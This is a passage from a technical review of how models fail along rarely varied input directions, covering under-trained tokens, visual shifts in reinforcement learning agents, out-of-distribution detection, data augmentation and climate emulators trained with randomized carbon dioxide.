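However, a model can fail to repeat a token for reasons unrelated to the token's input direction. Training also teaches the model that an absent token is never the right next word, so it may recognise the token and still be unable to produce it. For example, the start-of-text marker in the language model Jamba had a clearly trained embedding, but the model gave it a probability of only about 10⁻⁸ as an output.

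### Rare tokens in current models

Under-trained tokens are still common in 2026. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, audited 291 sets of published weights. In 67 of them, at least one token that real text can produce had an input embedding shorter than 10⁻⁶, compared with a typical length of about 1. All 67 were among the 190 models with separate input and output matrices. In models with a shared matrix, updates from the output layer keep the vectors at normal length, but they provide no evidence about what a token absent from the training data means as an input.

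Weight decay accounts almost exactly for the tiny embeddings in OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data are public. A sample of 364 million tokens from those data contained none of the 251 tokens whose embeddings are near zero. Weight decay should shrink the embeddings of all unseen tokens by the same factor. Of the 251 embeddings, 250 had lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², consistent with the shrinkage expected from the training schedule.

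The affected tokens include parts of Telugu and Basque words, and they can disrupt later training. In *gated* models such as Mamba, a factor computed from the current token multiplies the information from earlier text. A near-zero embedding makes this factor nearly zero, so the signal stays tiny through several layers. Each layer rescales its input, and for a tiny signal this can multiply the gradient by up to 1,000. The gradient eventually exceeds what 32-bit arithmetic can handle, and the usual safeguard against large gradients then sets the whole update to zero. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, about 20% of steps lost their updates this way. Transformers largely avoid this because attention brings in normal-sized signals from earlier tokens.

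Some untrained tokens are harmless because they never occur in valid text. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, examined the 256 single-byte tokens in four recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B. Of the 128 bytes outside the basic English character set, 13 had embeddings far shorter than those of trained tokens. These are the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text. They also found that embedding length is only a rough guide to how often a token occurred in training. In two of the models, frequency estimates based on length were too low by a factor of 50 or more for the other bytes.

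Broader tests find many more failures. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counted a token as faulty if a model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Across ten models, 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary failed at least one test, and 6.8% to 9.6% failed the repetition test alone. These figures do not estimate how many tokens lacked training data, because a model may have seen a token often and still miscount its letters. The number of failures also differs between models with the same vocabulary, from 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B to 15,878 in the 70B version.

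Tang and colleagues also showed that the choice of token causes many of the failures. They left the text and the model unchanged but replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string. Splitting each token into the two pieces it was merged from repaired 38 to 44% of faulty tokens in three models. Searching for the best replacement for each token repaired 85% on average across the ten models. For the repaired tokens, the model could already do the task when the same string was encoded along better-trained input directions.

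Closed models have faulty tokens too. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the published weights of gpt-oss to look for them in GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary. About 936 of some 200,000 embeddings were very short, but these belonged to reserved markers and single bytes. When asked to repeat one Cyrillic word, GPT-5 replied with the Malayalam word for "people". The token for the Cyrillic word was probably rare in training rather than absent.

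Researchers now routinely use Land and Bartolo's method. *From Where Words Come* (2026) uses it to compare vocabularies for computer code, and *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) uses it to find under-trained tokens to replace when adapting a model to specialised text. But all these audits count vocabulary entries without measuring how often people use them. A token that is rare in training text is usually rare in ordinary prompts too, so it hardly affects average test scores, even though it may be common in the prompts of someone writing in Telugu.

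### Visual changes in the features of game-playing agents

A new background changes thousands of pixels at once, so there is no list of rare inputs to check. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) measured which principal directions such changes follow. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a network, or agent, learns to act by trial and error from rewards. Their agents had an encoder, which turned each image into a list of numbers called features, and a policy, which chose an action from those features. The principal directions here are directions among the features, not the pixels.

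Their main test environment, LSP-Env, is a simple platform game in which the agent must run to the right past obstacles. The obstacles and the agent's position varied in training, but the visual style stayed the same. For the analysis, they held the game state fixed and changed the background, added moving shapes that resembled the agent, or changed the agent's appearance.

For each principal direction i of the training features, they compared the training mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ with the new values μᵢ′ and λᵢ′. The share of the *mean-shift energy* that lies in the K leading directions is

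Σ_{i≤K} (μᵢ′ − μᵢ)² / Σᵢ (μᵢ′ − μᵢ)².

Replacing the means with variances gives the share of the variance-shift energy. The table shows both for the ten leading directions out of 256.

| Visual change | Share of mean-shift energy | Share of variance-shift energy |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 87.5% | nearly all |
| Added shapes | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Agent's appearance | 85.2% | 99.4% |

These ten directions held more than 88% of the training variance, and the first alone held about 60%. The variance grew at least a thousandfold along some of the last directions, but only where it had been almost zero, so those directions still contributed almost nothing to the total. Zelezetsky and colleagues conclude that visual changes mostly move the features along directions in which they already varied.

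The variance figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Holding the game state fixed removes variation from the agent's position and the obstacles, so variance would fall even without a visual change. If it fell by the same fraction in every direction, the ten leading directions would still account for about 99% of the variance-shift energy, because the measure squares each change and the change in one direction is much larger than the others. Fixing the state can also change the means.

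Tests on other tasks gave similar results. In the Distracting Control Suite, which places real videos behind simulated moving bodies, the ten leading directions held 94 to 98% of the mean-shift energy for encoders trained on the tasks. A DINOv2 vision transformer, with its weights frozen after general training, behaved similarly under mild changes, but under stronger ones more of the variation fell outside its ten leading directions. In LSP-Env, inverting all the colours or combining the three visual changes also produced variation outside the leading directions.

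Even with these findings, the shifts could still lie along low-variance directions in the raw images. The background in LSP-Env never changed in training, so a new one changes the pixels along directions in which they had varied little. The encoder reduces 12,288 pixel values to 256 features, and it can turn a pixel change unlike those in training into a large change along a direction in which the features did vary in training.

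### Adding noise along the leading directions

If visual changes move the features along the leading directions, training the policy on features with added noise in those directions should make it more robust. Zelezetsky and colleagues call this *latent space perturbation*. During training, they replace the features z with

z + Σᵢ pᵢ √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a leading principal direction, εᵢ is a random number with variance 1, and pᵢ sets the size of the noise in training standard deviations. They used four directions in LSP-Env and one in the other environments, and recomputed them as the encoder changed.

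In LSP-Env, the noise raised the best average score under changed visuals by up to 20%. Performance peaked when the noise was at most about 0.9 standard deviations. The method beat the same agent without noise on each of five games from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. It did not always beat other methods, and one was clearly better on Heist. In a simulated task of opening a door with a robot arm, the average reward rose from about 13 to about 20.

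The gains suggest that poor responses along high-variance feature directions cause part of the failure. Adding noise of variance 1 in all 256 directions made the agent worse, which Zelezetsky and colleagues take as evidence that the leading directions are the right ones to perturb. This comparison is less informative because some of the last directions had a training variance of about 10⁻¹³, so the noise was millions of times larger than the usual variation there. A fairer comparison would scale the noise to the standard deviation of each low-variance direction.

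### What total energy leaves out

Shift energy measures how far the features move, but the error also depends on how the policy responds. Suppose a visual change moves the features by 10 along a direction with training variance 100 and by 0.1 along one with variance 0.0001. The first move accounts for 99.99% of the energy but is only one standard deviation, while the second is ten. Under the noise-amplification formula for linear regression, each direction adds error proportional to its squared displacement divided by its training variance, so the second move adds a hundred times as much error as the first.

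A real policy may respond less strongly than this along a low-variance direction, particularly if weight decay or early stopping has kept its slope small. Its response also differs between high-variance directions. Zelezetsky and colleagues moved the features of five Procgen agents by 0.9 standard deviations along the leading direction and measured how much the action probabilities changed. By their measure, the change was about twelve times as large in Heist as in Dodgeball.

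Another of their measurements makes it doubtful that the leading directions explain the whole failure. They calculated how far the training features would have to move, on average, to reproduce the distribution under changed visuals. In the ten leading directions, weighted by variance, the distance was about 0.6 training standard deviations. Training features often vary by that much along any one direction. The new features may combine familiar values in unfamiliar ways, as in the failures that Madan and colleagues found inside the training range, or the small part of the shift outside these ten directions may have a large effect.

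An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the part of the shift outside the ten leading directions and checking whether the agent recovers. Zelezetsky and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their energy shares show where most of the shift lies but not which part of it causes the errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Low-variance directions can also help a system recognise that an input is unfamiliar. Two standard scores for this purpose use the principal directions of the training features. Let cᵢ be the displacement of a new input's features from the training mean along direction i. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

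√(Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ),

which measures the displacement in training standard deviations. A common version for classifiers measures it from the nearest class average instead. The *residual norm* is

√(Σ_{i>k} cᵢ²),

the length of the part of the displacement that lies outside the k leading directions. It measures how poorly those directions describe the input.

The two scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. In this example, the residual norm leaves out only the direction with variance 100.

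| Displacement | Training variance along it | Mahalanobis distance | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.1 |

The residual norm cannot detect movement within the leading directions, however large, so it would miss most of the shift energy that Zelezetsky and colleagues measured. It also scores the ordinary displacement in the second row higher than the extreme one in the third. The Mahalanobis distance avoids both mistakes but depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate. If a variance is underestimated by a factor of a hundred, that direction's contribution to the distance is ten times too large. An eigenvalue of zero makes the formula unusable. Adding a constant to every eigenvalue prevents this but makes the score less sensitive along the low-variance directions.

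Both scores fail if the encoder gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this often happens when the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes. The two groups were hard to separate in plots of the leading principal components, and their Mahalanobis distances overlapped substantially. Removing the dominant components did not reliably solve the problem.

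They did find that unfamiliar images had relatively more variance outside the leading directions. Their detector therefore leaves the leading part of the features unchanged and applies a random transformation A to the rest. If r is the vector of coordinates outside the leading directions, one step moves the features by a distance

‖(A − I)r‖,

where I is the identity matrix, and an input that moves further is more likely to be unfamiliar. This score depends only on r. If A stretched every direction equally, it would be a multiple of the residual norm, so it too misses shifts within the leading directions.

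The detector outperformed three existing scores on images of skin diseases and on ImageNet, where photographs of scenes, wildlife and textures served as the unfamiliar inputs. Using the network's final features, it separated familiar from unfamiliar skin images perfectly. With features from earlier layers, the chance that an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one was only 64 to 88%. The low-variance directions that reveal an unfamiliar input therefore depend on the layer, and they need not correspond to low-variance directions of the pixels.

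The perfect score comes from a single dataset, and the figures for the detector without its random step are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report that this version ranks 99.8% of image pairs correctly but has a false-alarm rate of 42% when it catches 95% of the targets. With that false-alarm rate, it could rank at most 97.9% of pairs correctly. Their evidence that unfamiliar images vary more outside the leading directions does not depend on this result.

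It is also compatible with what Zelezetsky and colleagues found, because a visual change can have nearly all its energy in the leading directions and still be easiest to detect in the others, where familiar inputs vary little. The two studies also examined different kinds of shift. The game-playing agents saw the same task in a new visual style, while the classifiers saw pictures of unfamiliar objects. A detector that works well on unfamiliar objects may therefore miss a change of background that makes an agent fail.

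## Tests of data augmentation and of added training data

A developer who finds that the training data hardly vary in some direction can add labelled examples that vary more in that direction. *Data augmentation* alters existing inputs and either keeps their labels or changes them by a known rule. Alternatively, the developer can find the true label for each new input by running a simulator, making a measurement or asking a person.

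The a = b example, where the true rule is y = 2a + b, shows why the source of the labels matters. Adding small independent noise to a and b without changing the labels moves both slopes to about 1.5, whatever their starting values. The model then predicts no change when a rises and b falls by the same amount, but the true output rises. Adding one accurate measurement instead, an output of 1 at a = 0 and b = 1, gives the correct slopes of 2 and 1.

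### Input noise as a ridge penalty

Suppose a developer adds random noise ξ to every training input, with mean zero and variance s² in each direction, and keeps the labels. The average squared error of a linear model becomes

E[(y − wᵀ(x + ξ))²] = E[(y − wᵀx)²] + s²‖w‖².

The cross terms vanish because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the input and the label. The extra term is the ridge penalty, with γ = ns² for n training examples. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that small input noise has a similar effect on neural networks, where it penalises the slope of the output at the training inputs.

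With plenty of data, the noise multiplies the slope along a principal direction with variance λ by

λ/(λ + s²).

The table gives the result for s² = 0.01 and a true slope of 2.

| Training variance λ | Fraction of slope kept | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking the slope helps if the direction has no effect on the true output. With 1,000 examples and label noise of variance 1, the least-squares slope along the direction with λ = 0.0001 is typically wrong by 3.2. If the true slope is zero, the added noise reduces this error to about 0.03. If the true slope is 2, the shrunken slope is too small by 1.98, so the model barely responds when the input moves along the direction.

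The missing slope adds only 0.0004 to the mean squared error, so the harm would hardly show up in a held-out test. The developer has to know from some other source whether the direction matters.

### Gaussian noise and image frequencies

Noise that changes each pixel independently has the same variance along every wave, while the variance of photographs falls steeply with frequency. The formula therefore predicts that noise will mostly suppress a model's response to fine detail. If the photographs' variance falls with the square of the frequency, as approximated earlier, and the noise has one sixteenth of their variance along a wave with one cycle across the image, a linear model keeps 94% of its slope along that wave and only 6% along a wave with 16 cycles.

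Yin and colleagues trained deep networks with Gaussian noise added to every training image, drawing its strength at random up to a maximum, and compared the results with ordinary training. The table shows accuracy averaged over several severities of each corruption.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise added | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 76% | 74% |
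| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 43% | 68% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 42% | 68% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 58% | 62% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 44% | 36% |

The Fourier heat maps changed in the same way. Training with noise made networks much more robust to high-frequency waves, but it shrank the small range of low frequencies to which the ordinary network was robust. When Yin and colleagues added strong noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. Adversarial training produced a similar trade-off.

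The ridge formula accounts for the gains at high frequencies but not for the losses at low ones, since it never makes a slope larger. Yin and colleagues argue that the losses occur because a network that uses less fine detail depends more on the broad patterns of light and dark that fog and low contrast disturb. As support, they filtered high frequencies out of images before passing them to an ordinary network. Accuracy on pixelated CIFAR-10 images rose from 73% to 92%, while accuracy at reduced contrast fell from 82% to 69%.

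### Distortions that do not transfer

Training a network on one distortion may not help it with another that looks much the same to a person. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories and trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions. Each network classified images with its own distortion more accurately than human observers did. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount within fixed limits to every pixel. The reverse was also true.

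They then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. These networks did well on all eight but classified only 11 to 14% of images with the missing noise correctly. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

The variance along each direction cannot explain this failure. Both distortions alter pixels independently of their neighbours, so both spread over all frequencies, and in a linear model, training on either would give some protection against the other. But a deep network can learn to undo one pattern of damage, such as isolated black and white dots, without becoming less sensitive to small random changes in general.

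The results of Yin and colleagues look quite different. Training with Gaussian noise greatly improved their networks' accuracy on impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on all available corruptions except one, and repeated this with 13 different corruptions left out. Accuracy on the missing corruption was between 85% and 95%. Their images were much smaller than those of Geirhos and colleagues, and the kinds and strengths of noise differed. Geirhos and colleagues also cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made those images harder to recognise. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear from these results when training on one kind of noise improves accuracy on another.

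The benefit of augmentation can also fail to transfer between images, even when the alteration is the same. Image classifiers usually train on random crops, so each photograph appears in many positions during training. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) placed test images on a black background and moved them by a single pixel. In the more modern networks, the predicted class changed about 10% of the time when the image was about the usual size, and about 30% of the time when it was first shrunk to about 100 pixels, less than half the usual width.

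Predictions also changed when Azulay and Weiss used crops like those in training, so the failure did not require the unusual black background or small size. They measured how typical each test image was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, judged by a network's features. Predictions changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images and almost never for the most typical.

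Augmentation with shifted images trains a network to give the same answer to shifted copies of the training images only. A linear model has the same slope along a given direction for every input, so a slope learned from some inputs applies to all of them. A deep network, however, can respond differently to the same shift in different images. Azulay and Weiss trained one network on CIFAR-10 images that had been shrunk and shifted, and another on images that had been enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation mainly helped with test images altered in the same way.

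### Mixed augmentations and added waves

If training on one kind of alteration protects a network mainly against that kind, training on a wider variety should protect it against more. Hendrycks and colleagues built AugMix on this idea. It passes an image through three random chains of simple operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of brightness levels, then blends the results with each other and with the original image, using random weights. An added term in the loss penalises the network for giving different class probabilities to the original and two altered copies. The operations exclude the noise, blur and other corruptions used in the tests.

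| Training of a Wide ResNet | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0% |
| One random chain and consistency penalty | 14.7% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% |
| Blended chains and consistency penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Variety alone gave the largest part of the improvement. AugMix also made the network much more robust to middle and high frequencies without the loss at low frequencies that Gaussian noise causes. Yin and colleagues saw a similar benefit from AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. Without its brightness and contrast operations, AutoAugment raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 86%. It helped with fog and contrast as well as noise, though accuracy on pixelated images fell slightly.

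Neither method covers every wave. To address this, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added to the AugMix operations single waves with random frequencies and orientations, and lengths of at most 2. For the test, they applied each wave in turn to the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using a phase that never occurred in training.

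| Length of test wave | Ordinary, average (worst wave) | AugMix, average (worst wave) | AugMix with waves, average (worst wave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% (83%) | 12% (38%) | 6% (8%) |
| 2 | 46% (88%) | 28% (83%) | 9% (15%) |
| 3 | 60% (90%) | 42% (89%) | 13% (27%) |
| 4 | 68% (90%) | 53% (90%) | 19% (44%) |

These are error rates, and random guessing would give 90%. AugMix alone left some waves almost as harmful as before, which is only partly visible in its average error. Training on the waves nearly removed the weakness up to length 2. Beyond that length, the errors grew again, but more slowly than in the other networks.

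The benefit for natural corruptions was smaller. Adding waves to AugMix lowered average error on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 10.9% to 9.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast changes and impulse noise. Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether robustness to individual waves reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those waves. The earlier fog experiment suggests that it does not, because noise that matched fog's strength in every wave made real fog harder to classify.

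All these methods assume that an altered image keeps its original class. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, changing a bird's colours makes it look like a different species. The training label is then wrong, and the network learns to ignore a difference it needs to tell the species apart. More varied alterations make such mistakes more likely unless someone chooses operations that suit the task.

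Most of these experiments used small classifiers from before 2023. Training now routinely includes crops, colour changes and blur. DINOv2 uses all three, but the small DINOv2 model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained was still far less accurate on high-frequency corruptions than on clean images.

### How much a few labelled examples can add

New examples with true labels can supply information about a direction instead of an assumption about it. Suppose they make up a fraction f of the training set and have variance v along a direction where the original data have variance λ. If both groups have the same average, the combined variance is

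(1 − f)λ + fv.

For λ = 0.0001, v = 1 and f = 1%, the variance rises to 0.0101, about a hundred times its old value. In linear regression, the error variance of the fitted slope falls by the same factor. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary examples alone would take about a hundred times as many examples.

The calculation assumes that the new examples vary independently along that direction. Data from a warmer climate with more carbon dioxide add variance, but mostly along the direction in which temperature and carbon dioxide already rise together. Separating their effects also requires data from warm oceans with little carbon dioxide and cold oceans with a lot.

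### Simulations with random carbon dioxide

Clark and colleagues created such data with SHiELD, the model that their emulator reproduces. They ran nine simulations of five years each, after a three-month start-up period. All nine used the same ocean, which followed an average yearly cycle of temperature and sea ice while the whole surface warmed by an extra 1 K per year. Carbon dioxide changed abruptly every 30 days to

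X = 2ⁿX₀,

with n drawn at random between −2 and 2. X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration of 363 parts per million, with three simulations for each. The concentration could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times that level, independently of how far the ocean had warmed. Drawing n evenly made each doubling equally common, which suits carbon dioxide because its warming effect grows roughly with the number of doublings. The 30-day interval gave the stratosphere time to adjust to each new value.

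They then trained a new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, on a mixture of these and older simulations. For comparison, they trained the same design on the same total number of simulated years, but without the new data.

| Source of training data | With random carbon dioxide | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations of recent history | 30 years | 45 years |
| Settled climates at 1, 2 and 4 times the 1997 carbon dioxide | 30 years | 45 years |
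| Random carbon dioxide | 30 years | 0 |
| Total | 90 years | 90 years |

The earlier emulators needed more data. ACE2-SHiELD trained on about 132 years of recent history, and ACE2-SOM on 120 years of settled climates.

### Errors before and after

The tests included ordinary conditions, in which ocean temperature and carbon dioxide change roughly together, and conditions in which they do not. The second column of the table describes the earlier emulator that suits each test.

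| Test | Earlier emulator | New design without random carbon dioxide | New design with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, 1980 to 2020 | R² of 0.86–0.88 for yearly global temperature | – | R² of 0.81–0.93 |
| Settled climate with 3 times the carbon dioxide | Accurate | – | Similarly accurate, no drift |
| Carbon dioxide rising 2% a year | Accurate near the surface, sudden jumps in the stratosphere | – | Similar near the surface, smaller jumps |
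| History with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level | Warms by only about 0.3 K | Fairly accurate near the surface, stratosphere too cold | Close to SHiELD |
| Ocean 4 K warmer | Land cools | Better, but still inaccurate | Surface air temperature within 0.22 K (root mean square) |
| Unseen sequence of random carbon dioxide | Surface air temperature follows carbon dioxide | Smaller errors, but the stratosphere adjusts almost at once | Close to SHiELD |
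| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, first 90 days | Atmosphere warms far too fast | Slower, but still too fast | Close to SHiELD |
| Same, over ten years | Too fast except for the ocean surface | Does not reach the right final climate | Follows SHiELD to the new climate |

R² is the share of the year-to-year variation that the emulator reproduces. The new emulator performed about as well as the earlier ones on the tests they had passed, and much better on the tests that separate the two inputs.

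The emulator trained with the new data also got the pattern of the early response right. When carbon dioxide quadruples over a cold ocean, evaporation should fall over most of the sea surface in the first week. It rose in ACE2-SOM and in the new design without random carbon dioxide, but fell by roughly the right amount with the new data. The emulator also reproduced the loss of low cloud over the oceans. It does not predict clouds directly, but reflected sunlight decreased in the same places as in SHiELD.

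These results are strong, but the tests did not go far beyond the new data. The added simulations warmed the ocean uniformly by up to 5 K, so the training data now covered both the direction and the range of a uniform 4 K warming. The same is true of sudden jumps in carbon dioxide. The added simulations hardly help with the patch experiments of Van Loon and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, which warm only one part of the ocean.

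Sea ice also varied little in the training data, following the same yearly cycle in 60 of the 90 years. The new emulator's pattern of surface air temperature was slightly less accurate than ACE2-SHiELD's, mostly near sea ice, and Clark and colleagues suggest that this limited variation may be the cause. In a separate stability test, the emulator ran stably for 1,000 years in three of four climates. In the fourth, stratospheric moisture fell to almost zero in year 506, and global surface air temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years. Neither the random carbon dioxide data nor the energy constraint appeared to be the main cause.

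### What the energy constraint contributed

The new emulator also had a hard constraint on the total energy of the atmosphere. After each six-hour step, it adds the same correction to the temperature everywhere,

δT = [Δt(F + H) − ΔE]/C.

ΔE is the predicted change in the atmosphere's energy, F is the predicted rate at which energy flows in, and Δt is the length of the step. C is the energy needed to warm the atmosphere by one degree. H is a constant 1.13 watts per square metre that accounts for a small steady imbalance in SHiELD. The correction makes the global energy budget add up, but the emulator still has to predict F correctly.

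Clark and colleagues trained emulators with and without the random data, and with and without the constraint, starting each of the four combinations from two sets of random weights. The constraint made no consistent difference when carbon dioxide was fixed or when the ocean was 4 K warmer. When carbon dioxide quadrupled suddenly, the constraint slowed the excessive warming in emulators trained without the random data, but not enough to match SHiELD. Emulators trained with the random data followed SHiELD with or without the constraint, and approximately conserved energy even without it.

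The new data therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the matching design. That design's gain over the earlier emulators is harder to attribute to any one change, because Clark and colleagues changed the architecture, the loss and the mixture of older data together. Two starting points per version are also too few to detect a small benefit from the constraint.

### Fine-tuning on a warmer climate

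A small sample from a new climate may be enough to adapt an emulator that already works in another. Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing*, trained networks to predict sea-surface temperature and currents one day ahead from their present values, the wind and the air temperature. The networks were trained on 4,000 days from a simulation with pre-industrial carbon dioxide. In a simulation where carbon dioxide doubled, they predicted sea-surface temperatures that were too low almost everywhere.

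They then continued training their best network on consecutive days from the start of the warmer simulation. They tested it on a period from another simulation, after carbon dioxide had more than doubled.

| Days of warmer climate added | Temperature error (°C) | Correlation of kinetic energy with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.907 |
| 40 | 0.520 | 0.846 |
| 200 | 0.401 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.367 | 0.931 |

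The same network's temperature error was 0.334°C in the pre-industrial climate. Adding 200 days of training data removed about three quarters of the error above that level. Adding 40 days removed the overall cold bias but made the currents less accurate and introduced warm errors in the Southern Ocean. Forty consecutive days cover only part of one season, and Dheeshjith and colleagues suspect that the network may have overfitted this small sample.

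Another of their tests shows that random noise reveals little about the effect of a climate shift. At each step, they added noise to the wind and air temperature with a standard deviation one quarter of each variable's own. This raised the temperature error in the pre-industrial climate only from 0.334 to 0.337°C, whereas the simulation with doubled carbon dioxide raised it to 0.641°C. Random changes partly cancel across the ocean and over time, while a warmer atmosphere keeps pushing the whole surface temperature in the same direction.

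Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a network about another climate, but the network may not learn the separate effects of inputs that change together. This limitation matters less for an ocean emulator that receives no carbon dioxide input, but the same method would not by itself fix the failures of ACE2-SHiELD.

### Choosing directions and paying for labels

Nine simulations with random carbon dioxide amount to about 47 simulated years, including the start-up periods, compared with 2,616 for the patch experiment. The difference is largely because Clark and colleagues varied only two directions, carbon dioxide and the average ocean temperature, while the patch experiment changed 109 parts of the ocean one by one. Clark and colleagues could also use a new carbon dioxide concentration every 30 days because the atmosphere responds quickly. A slower part of the climate, such as the deep ocean,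 would need much longer simulations for each value.

According to linear theory, varying several directions independently at the same time does not increase the noise in each fitted slope. One simulation can therefore provide evidence about several directions, as the simulations with random carbon dioxide did for two, and this could reduce the number of simulations needed. Randomly warming and cooling many ocean patches in the same simulation would extend the idea, although nonlinear interactions between patches could make their effects harder to separate.

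Researchers still have to decide which directions matter. Methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols (small airborne particles) also affect the climate, and can vary independently of carbon dioxide. Aerosols also differ from place to place, so they add many directions. Clark and colleagues consider how to design training data for these influences an open question. For photographs, Geirhos and colleagues argue that there are unlimited possible distortions, so a network can't be trained on all of them.

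### When no simulator can supply labels

Clark and colleagues could label any combination of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide because they were emulating a simulator. An emulator of the real atmosphere has no source of correct labels for combinations that have not been observed. Adding simulated examples to the historical record would give the emulator evidence about the directions missing from that record, but it would also learn the simulator's errors. It is not yet known whether an emulator can be more accurate than physics-based models in the observed period and still respond plausibly to new conditions.

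Developers can still alter the historical inputs. Yermakov and colleagues trained a version of ACE on ERA5 while hiding up to 20 of its 43 input variables at random. They replaced each hidden variable with its average and used extra inputs to mark which ones were missing. They kept the labels the same, so the network had to predict the next state from the remaining variables. They hoped this would make the network less dependent on any single input.

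They combined this with *global mean removal*. Before each step, they subtracted the global average surface temperature from every temperature field and gave that average to the network as a separate input. The network predicted departures from the average, and they then added the average back. If the ocean warms, the predicted air temperature therefore rises too, unless the network's predicted departures offset the increase.

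The table shows the error in yearly global air temperature for 2015 to 2024, after training on 1979 to 2008. Carbon dioxide was not an input.

| Emulator | Neither change | Hidden inputs only | Global mean removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-degree grid, one training run each | 0.30 K | 0.51 K | 0.40 K | 0.27 K |
| Four-degree grid, average of five runs | 0.51 K | 0.48 K | 0.26 K | 0.17 K |

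Combining the two changes worked best on both grids, but the effect of each change alone differed between the grids. On the coarser grid, global mean removal provided most of the improvement. On the finer grid, each change alone increased the error. These figures come from single training runs, and without either change the error on the coarser grid had a standard deviation of 0.11 K between runs, so some of the difference between the grids may be due to chance.

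Hiding inputs also made predictions of atmospheric moisture worse in the test years. On the finer grid with global mean removal, the error rose from 0.54 to 0.73 kilograms per square metre, and the simulated air became too dry. Hiding a variable can train a network to predict without it, but the historical labels contain no new evidence about what happens when only that variable changes. In the a = b example, a model that is not given b learns to predict 3a, which is wrong when b differs from a.

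## Tests of models with built-in physical constraints

A developer who can't obtain labels along some input direction may still know something about how the output should behave along it. For example, a physicist may know that an experiment works the same way whichever way the apparatus faces, without having tried every orientation. Building such knowledge into a model fixes its response along some input directions, so the data need to determine its response only along the others.

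In the a = b example, the training data determine the sum of the slopes, p + q = 3, but not their difference. One more correct equation determines both slopes, provided the data do not already supply it.

| Constraint added | True of y = 2a + b? | Slopes p, q that remain | Response when b alone rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a has twice the effect of b (p = 2q) | Yes | 2, 1 | 1 (correct) |
| Raising b by 1 raises the output by 1 (q = 1) | Yes | 2, 1 | 1 (correct) |
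| Raising both by 1 raises the output by 3 (p + q = 3) | Yes | Any pair with this sum | Anything |
| Swapping a and b changes nothing (p = q) | No | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 (wrong) |

All four constraints are compatible with a perfect fit to the training data, including the false one.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is built into the model's architecture, so it holds for every input. Suppose both ends of a metal rod stay at 0°C, and a network must predict the temperature at position x between 0 and 1. If the network computes v(x) and the model predicts x(1 − x)v(x), the prediction is zero at both ends whatever the weights are. *Reliability-Aware Hard--Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) gives the general form h + mv, where h has the required value on the boundary and m is zero there. Changing the inputs can also impose a hard constraint. A network that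 receives only the sine and cosine of an angle must give the same output after a full turn.

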